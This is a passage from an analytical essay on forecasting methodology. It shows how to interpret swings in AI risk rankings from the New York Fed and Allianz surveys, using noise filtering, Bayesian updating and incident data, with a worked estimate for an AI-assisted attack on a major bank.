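Specialists' estimates still reflect some knowledge. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI specialists and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different aims would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.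 Field's sample was small, and concern could lead to familiarity rather than the reverse, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the risk. LEAP's panelists gave reasons for tying risk to the speed of progress, and their estimates followed from those reasons.

Specialists probably know something about what would make AI more dangerous, but much less about whether the risk is 1%, 5% or 10%. If so, an estimate that stays at 5% is weak evidence that the danger has not changed, because respondents might have given the same number after good news or bad. Asking the same LEAP panelists the catastrophe questions again, in the same wording, would give better evidence, because any constant effect of the question format would cancel out when the two rounds were compared.

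## How should a forecaster adjust for a swing?

A swing is good evidence about what respondents think and weak evidence about what will happen, so most of the adjustment consists of keeping the two apart. It takes five steps:

1. Go back from ranks to shares or scores, and work out which events respondents could have known about.
2. Remove the part of the change that is probably error.
3. Estimate how much of the rest will last, given the type of shock behind it.
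4. Ask what respondents know that the forecaster has not already counted.
5. Check the result against losses, incidents and measures of AI's abilities.

This section uses the New York Fed's survey as its example. The share of contacts naming AI rose from 50% in spring 2026 to 87% in the autumn. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability that, before the end of 2027, an AI-assisted cyberattack stops one of the ten largest US banks from making payments for at least 24 hours and a US regulator confirms it. On 12 November 2026, the day before the Federal Reserve published the 87% figure, the forecaster put this probability at 5%.

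### Back to shares and dates

AI moved from third place to first, which could reflect a gain of two points or of 60. The counts are more useful because they show the size of the change, from ten of 20 contacts naming AI in the spring to 20 of 23 in the autumn. If an organisation publishes only ranks, as AXA does, a forecaster can note the direction of the change but cannot carry out the second step.

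The contacts answered after Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, but before Nvidia's latest troubles and, as 信報財經新聞 pointed out, before the results of the US midterm elections. The 87% therefore contains no reaction to Nvidia's troubles or the election results, and the forecaster should judge each of them separately. A forecaster who raised an estimate because of Mythos in April should not raise it again in November because the contacts had reacted to Mythos.

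### Removing the noise

A simple model treats each published share as a true opinion plus an error. The true opinion drifts a little between surveys, and the error is new each time. The forecaster keeps a running estimate of the opinion and moves it part of the way towards each new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (new reading − old estimate)

K is the gain, the fraction of a newly observed change that the forecaster accepts as real. Its best value depends on q, the variance of the true change between two surveys divided by the variance of the error. The derivation measures all uncertainty in units of the error variance, so the error itself counts as 1:

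1. Let P be the forecaster's uncertainty after the last reading. By the next survey, opinion has drifted, so the uncertainty has grown to P + q.
2. The best weight for the new reading is the forecaster's uncertainty divided by the total: K = (P + q) ÷ (P + q + 1).
3. After the reading, the uncertainty is (1 − K) × (P + q), which works out to exactly K.
4. After many surveys the uncertainty settles at a constant level, so P also equals K. Putting K in place of P in step 2 gives K² + qK − q = 0.
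5. The positive solution is K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) ÷ 2.

If opinion never changes, q is 0 and so is K. If the surveys contain no error, q is infinite and K is 1.

The calculation works better on log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, than on percentages, because a change of a few percentage points shifts the odds more near 100% than near 50%. The log odds are 0 at 50% and 1.90 at 87%.

| q | Meaning | K | Filtered log odds | Filtered share |
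|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | True changes are typically half as large as errors | 0.39 | 0.74 | 68% |
| 1 | True changes and errors are typically the same size | 0.62 | 1.17 | 76% |

With so few contacts, chance in who took part gives each reading an error variance of about 1 ÷ (number who named AI) + 1 ÷ (number who did not). That is 0.2 for the spring and 0.38 for the autumn. At an average error variance of 0.3, a q of 1 means that true opinion typically moves in half a year by the equivalent of a shift from 50% to 63%, and a q of 0.25 means a shift from 50% to 57%. A forecaster who thinks the larger move is normal for investors should choose the higher gain.

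These results assume that the spring figure of 50% was exactly right. Running the filter from spring 2025, when 9% named AI, gives lower results.

| Survey | Published | Filtered, q = 0.25 | Filtered, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Autumn 2025 | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Spring 2026 | 50% | 26% | 37% |
| Autumn 2026 | 87% | 52% | 73% |

All three readings after the first were above the running estimate. Independent errors would rarely produce that pattern, so opinion was probably climbing steadily, which the model doesn't account for. The filter therefore lags, and 52% is almost certainly too low. When this happens, it is better to restart from the second-to-last reading, as the first calculation did. The example continues with 72%, the midpoint of 68% and 76%.

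### How little a short series says about q

In principle, a forecaster can estimate q from how often changes reverse. An error that pushes one reading up makes the change into that reading too large and the change after it too small, so errors produce reversals that lasting changes do not. If the model is right, the average product of two successive changes equals minus the error variance, and the average squared change equals the variance of the true changes plus twice the error variance. A forecaster can calculate q from those two averages alone.

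Allianz has published three editions of shares for nine risks besides AI, which makes a small test possible.

| Risk | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Change, 2025 to 2026 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | +2 | +4 | +8 |
| Business interruption | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Natural catastrophes | +3 | −8 | −24 |
| Laws and regulation | +6 | +1 | +6 |
| Climate change | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire and explosion | −2 | −4 | +8 |
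| Political risks | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Macroeconomic developments | −4 | −1 | +4 |
| Market developments | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The products add up to +1, so the estimated error variance is slightly negative, though a true variance can't be. This suggests that errors in Allianz's global shares are too small to detect and that K is close to 1. Even the one large reversal, in natural catastrophes, had a real cause, the quiet hurricane season.

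The same method gives meaningless estimates for a single risk in the New York Fed's survey. The share naming higher long-term interest rates went up, down and up again, which implies a K of 0. AI's share went up three times in a row, which implies a K of 1. Counting reversals across many risks would help, but slowly. In the model, successive changes go in opposite directions 65% of the time if q is 0.25 and 61% of the time if q is 1. Reliably distinguishing those values of q would take more than a thousand pairs of changes, and a survey of a dozen risks twice a year yields 24 pairs a year.

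The forecaster therefore has to choose q largely by judgment, and should try two values. If the final answer is nearly the same under both, the choice matters little.

### How much of the rise will last

Earlier surges in the New York Fed's survey kept between none and three quarters of their rise after six months. A forecaster who multiplies the filtered rise by those fractions would discount for error twice, because the fractions come from published shares and already reflect errors disappearing. If true opinion stayed at 72%, the next published share would on average be 72%, which would erase 15 points of the 37-point published rise.

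Any further discount should depend on the type of shock. The fractions in this table are rough defaults based on a few precedents.

| Type of shock | Precedent | Share of the filtered rise to keep for one more edition |
|---|---|---|
| An event whose cause can end | Oil shock of spring 2026 | About half |
| A build-up that has not yet broken | House prices before 2008, long-term interest rates | About three quarters, with a wide range |
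| Incidents that keep hitting many firms | Cyber incidents | Nearly all |

Cyber risk is the best example of the last type. According to Börsen-Zeitung's *Artificial Intelligence a growing risk for companies*, it rose from 12% of mentions on Allianz's list, when it ranked eighth, to 38% ten years later in the 2025 edition. That is an average of under three points a year, and it rose another four points in the next edition.

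The New York Fed's contacts mostly fear an investment boom that has not ended, so AI belongs in the middle row. Keeping three quarters of the 22-point filtered rise gives a forecast of about 66% for spring 2027. With 20 contacts, the published figure could easily be 50% or 80%. An AI crash before then would make this forecast useless, because contacts might name the crash's consequences instead of AI.

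### From a share to a probability

None of this has changed the 5% yet. The 66% and the 72% estimate how many contacts would name AI, and a contact who gives the bank attack a 3% chance may name AI as readily as one who gives it 30%. The contacts may not have had an attack in mind, since the AI item also covers share prices and complicated financing. In the autumn round they named AI most often, but 樊 reported that they thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt would do the worst damage.

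Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading if the attack is coming ÷ chance of this reading if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Moving from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds by 2.1, so a forecaster who makes that change because of the 87% is implying that such a reading is about twice as likely if the attack is coming as if it isn't.

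Suppose, generously, that each contact has a 60% chance of naming AI if the attack is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't. If the 23 contacts formed their opinions independently, the 20 who named AI would multiply the odds by 1.2 each and the three who didn't by 0.8 each. The total factor is 1.2²⁰ × 0.8³, or about 20, and the 5% becomes 51%. But professional investors read much the same research and the same newspapers. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, 23 contacts carry about as much information as two independent ones:

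effective number = 23 ÷ (1 + 22 × 0.5) = 1.9

The factor then falls to about 1.3, and the 5% becomes 6.3%.

Even that is too much, because the forecaster has read the same news. The 5% already reflects everything public that worried the contacts, from the April restriction of Mythos to the growth in AI debt. The likelihood ratio must therefore compare two worlds with identical news. Contacts who know only the news will give the same answers in both, so the answers can make a difference only if some contacts know something more, such as an unreported break-in at their own bank.

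| Treatment of the 87% | Odds multiplied by | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 independent opinions | 20 | 51% |
| Overlapping opinions, worth about two | 1.3 | 6.3% |
| Overlapping opinions, with public news already counted | 1.1 | 5.5% |

The factor of 1.1 is a guess. It would be right if, given the news, a survey reading this high had a 55% chance of occurring when the attack was coming and a 50% chance when it wasn't. A forecaster who had paid no attention to AI all year could reasonably use the larger factor, because the survey would summarize news they had missed.

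It also helps to use the survey item closest to the question. The share of contacts who named cyberattacks rose from 20% to 43%, which the same filter turns into 28% to 33%. That is a clearer sign of the risk of a bank attack than the 87%, but it also came from contacts reading the same news.

### Checking against losses, incidents and abilities

Outside evidence can change the estimate more than the ranking does. Insurance claims are reassuring so far, but they are a poor gauge because most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in a loss. Claims data would not put AI among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to an Allianz announcement reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026). Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, described a large retailer whose supply-chain platform went down in an outage that AI had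 not caused. The retailer relied on AI for forecasting, stock and warehouse work, so distribution centres fell back on paper and picked the wrong products. An insurer that doesn't track dependence on AI would record this as an ordinary outage.

Other counts are rising quickly:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents recorded by the MIT AI Risk Initiative | 179 in 2023, 307 in 2024 | 453 in 2025 |
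| US securities class actions related to AI | 7 in 2023, 16 in 2025 | 22 in the first eight months of 2026 |
| AI-related cybercrime losses in the US (FBI) | n/a | $893 million in 2025 |

Incident counts have some of the same faults as the rankings. Incident databases depend heavily on reports from journalists and others, and journalists write more about AI failures when AI is in the news. Lawsuits are firmer evidence because courts record them, though lawyers also follow trends. The FBI's figure for AI-related losses in 2025 is large, but it equals about a twentieth of all US cybercrime losses in 2024, which came to $16.6 billion according to the FBI total that Allianz quoted.

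For the bank attack, the most relevant measure is how many software flaws attackers are newly using. VulnCheck's counts imply a rise from about 80 a month in the first half of 2026 to perhaps 200 a month by mid-November. The insurance broker Marsh also saw a sharp rise in the cyber incidents that businesses report, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Suppose the forecaster's 5% relied on figures that ended in June. If the risk to large banks grew in proportion to the number of exploited flaws, it would be 2.5 times as high. Large banks defend themselves far better than the owners of most hacked websites do, so the forecaster might pass on only a quarter of the increase and multiply the risk by about 1.4:

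1 − (1 − 0.055)^1.4 ≈ 7.6%

Without the survey, the final estimate would have been 6.9%, about 0.7 points lower. The attack figures added about two points. The quarter is the weakest number in the calculation. If banks were no better protected than anyone else, the estimate would be above 12%, so the forecaster should spend more time on the quarter than on the choice of q.

### When to discount less

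The best reason to give a swing more weight is that respondents know things the public doesn't. Allianz's respondents include claims experts and underwriters, who see losses before anyone publishes them. Allianz and The D&O Diary, a blog about lawsuits against company directors, surveyed 250 people who work in insurance for directors and officers. Hinton reported that 86% expected AI-related claims to have a major impact on that business. These people receive early notice of claims, so their view of lawsuits deserves more weight than a general manager's, though it is less useful on bank attacks. Their industry also sells insurance against the danger, so they may overstate it. If an organiser publishes results by occupation, a forecaster can check whether people with access to claims changed their answers more than the others did. If everyone's answers changed by the same amount, news they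 had all seen probably caused the rise.

Repeated incidents justify a smaller discount for the chance that a swing will fade, because each new one reminds respondents of the danger and adds to the evidence for it, whereas a single dramatic case only reminds them.

When surveys agree, a forecaster can be more confident that opinion has moved, but not that the risk has become more probable. Averaging two equally good surveys of the same opinion, with independent errors, halves the error variance and so doubles q. If the gain was 0.39, it rises to 0.50, and the filtered share rises from 68% to 72%. If the gain was 0.62, it rises to 0.73, and the filtered share rises from 76% to 80%. But the AXA experts, the New York Fed's contacts and Allianz's respondents all follow the same news. Their agreement shows that concern has spread, but they could all be making the same mistake about the risk.

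Finally, some groups have a record of revising their estimates too little. If a group's past revisions have typically covered only half the distance to the outcome, a forecaster should double the next one. Forecasters have such a record on the pace of AI progress but not on AI losses, so this correction should apply only to forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

### Would a simpler rule do?

Anyone can average the last three editions without choosing q, but doing so is equivalent to a particular choice. The readings in that average have a mean age of one edition, the same as in a filter with a K of 0.5. On a yearly survey, half of that filter's weight is on readings at least a year old.

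In a rough comparison across the nine Allianz risks, predicting each 2026 share from the 2025 share alone gives an average error of 2.4 points, while predicting it from the average of the 2024 and 2025 shares gives 3.1 points. With thousands of respondents, there is little noise to remove, so averaging mostly discards recent information. Results from the New York Fed's survey are mixed. For long-term interest rates, the average of the two 2025 rounds missed the spring 2026 share by six points, while the latest reading missed it by 23. For AI, the average missed by about 30 points and the latest reading by 20.

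Ignoring rankings altogether is a reasonable rule, at least for estimating the probability of a specific harm. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower scores are better. On average, using the wrong probability raises the score by the square of its distance from the right one. If 5.5% was the right estimate after the survey, a forecaster who ignored the survey and stayed at 5% would add about 0.00002 to their expected score. One who treated the contacts as independent and moved to 51% would add 0.2, roughly 9,000 times as much. A forecaster with little time would therefore do better to read the incident figures instead of the rankings.

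The full procedure is worthwhile when the forecast depends on concern itself. An insurer forecasting demand for AI cover, or a lobbyist guessing what boards will ask for next year, needs to know how many managers are worried and for how long. They could stop the calculation after the third step.

### A forecast for the next Allianz barometer

Allianz published the last edition of its Risk Barometer on 14 January 2026, so the next should appear in mid-January 2027, based on answers from October and November 2026. As of early December 2026, the forecast is that 38% of responses will name AI, with an 80% chance that the share will be between 29% and 48%. There is about an 80% chance that the share will exceed last year's 32%, and a 25% chance that AI will overtake cyber incidents and rank first. The forecast is void if Allianz renames the AI item again or changes the limit of three choices.

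The forecast starts from 32% rather than a filtered figure, because errors in Allianz's global shares seem to be small. The new label probably added a few points to the 32%, but those points should stay because the label will presumably be the same. The odds then rise by 30%, compared with a fourfold rise the year before, to allow for what has happened since Allianz's respondents last answered: Mythos, the surge in software flaws, the September coverage of extinction risk and the jump in concern among the New York Fed's contacts. The increase is limited because each respondent has only three choices, some of the same worries will lead respondents to choose cyber incidents instead, and a bad storm season could restore some of the eight points that natural catastrophes lost.

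The result will also test the simpler rules, which give very different answers.

| Rule | Forecast for AI's share |
|---|---|
| Filter with K = 0.39 | 16% |
| Average of the last three editions | 17% |
| Filter with K = 0.62 | 21% |
| Same as last year | 32% |
| The forecast above | 38% |
| Odds multiply by 4.2 again | 67% |

A share below 25% would suggest that last year's jump was mostly a passing reaction, and that large samples can mislead more than the small test on nine risks implied. A share above 50% would mean that concern is still rising, so any filter without a trend would have been the wrong tool.

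### What survey organisers could change

Most of the guesswork above arises because organisers don't publish information they already have or could collect with one more question. They could publish the exact number of people who chose each risk and the number of respondents who had also answered the previous edition. If the New York Fed's staff added that second number to their box, readers would know how much of a 37-point rise could come from a change in the contacts surveyed.

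They could also record the date of each answer and publish shares by week. Allianz takes answers for two months and the Forum for six weeks, long enough for a major event to happen partway through. With 3,000 respondents, weekly shares would show whether a release or an attack had changed people's answers.

Allianz could invite some of the same people back each year at almost no cost, since its customers and brokers are easy to find again. If the correlation between a person's answers in two successive years is 0.6, surveying the same 500 people in both years measures a change as precisely as surveying 1,250 new people in each year. This panel could run alongside the usual open survey.

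The most useful addition to the Allianz survey would be one probability question, worded the same way every year, such as "What is the chance that an AI failure or AI-assisted attack will cost your company more than $1 million in the next 12 months?" Allianz could also ask whether the company had suffered such a loss in the past 12 months. The first question would produce forecasts instead of a ranking, and these could be checked a year later against answers to the second, without anyone having to find AI's part in an insurance claim. The second question would also separate respondents with first-hand experience from those who had only read about AI.
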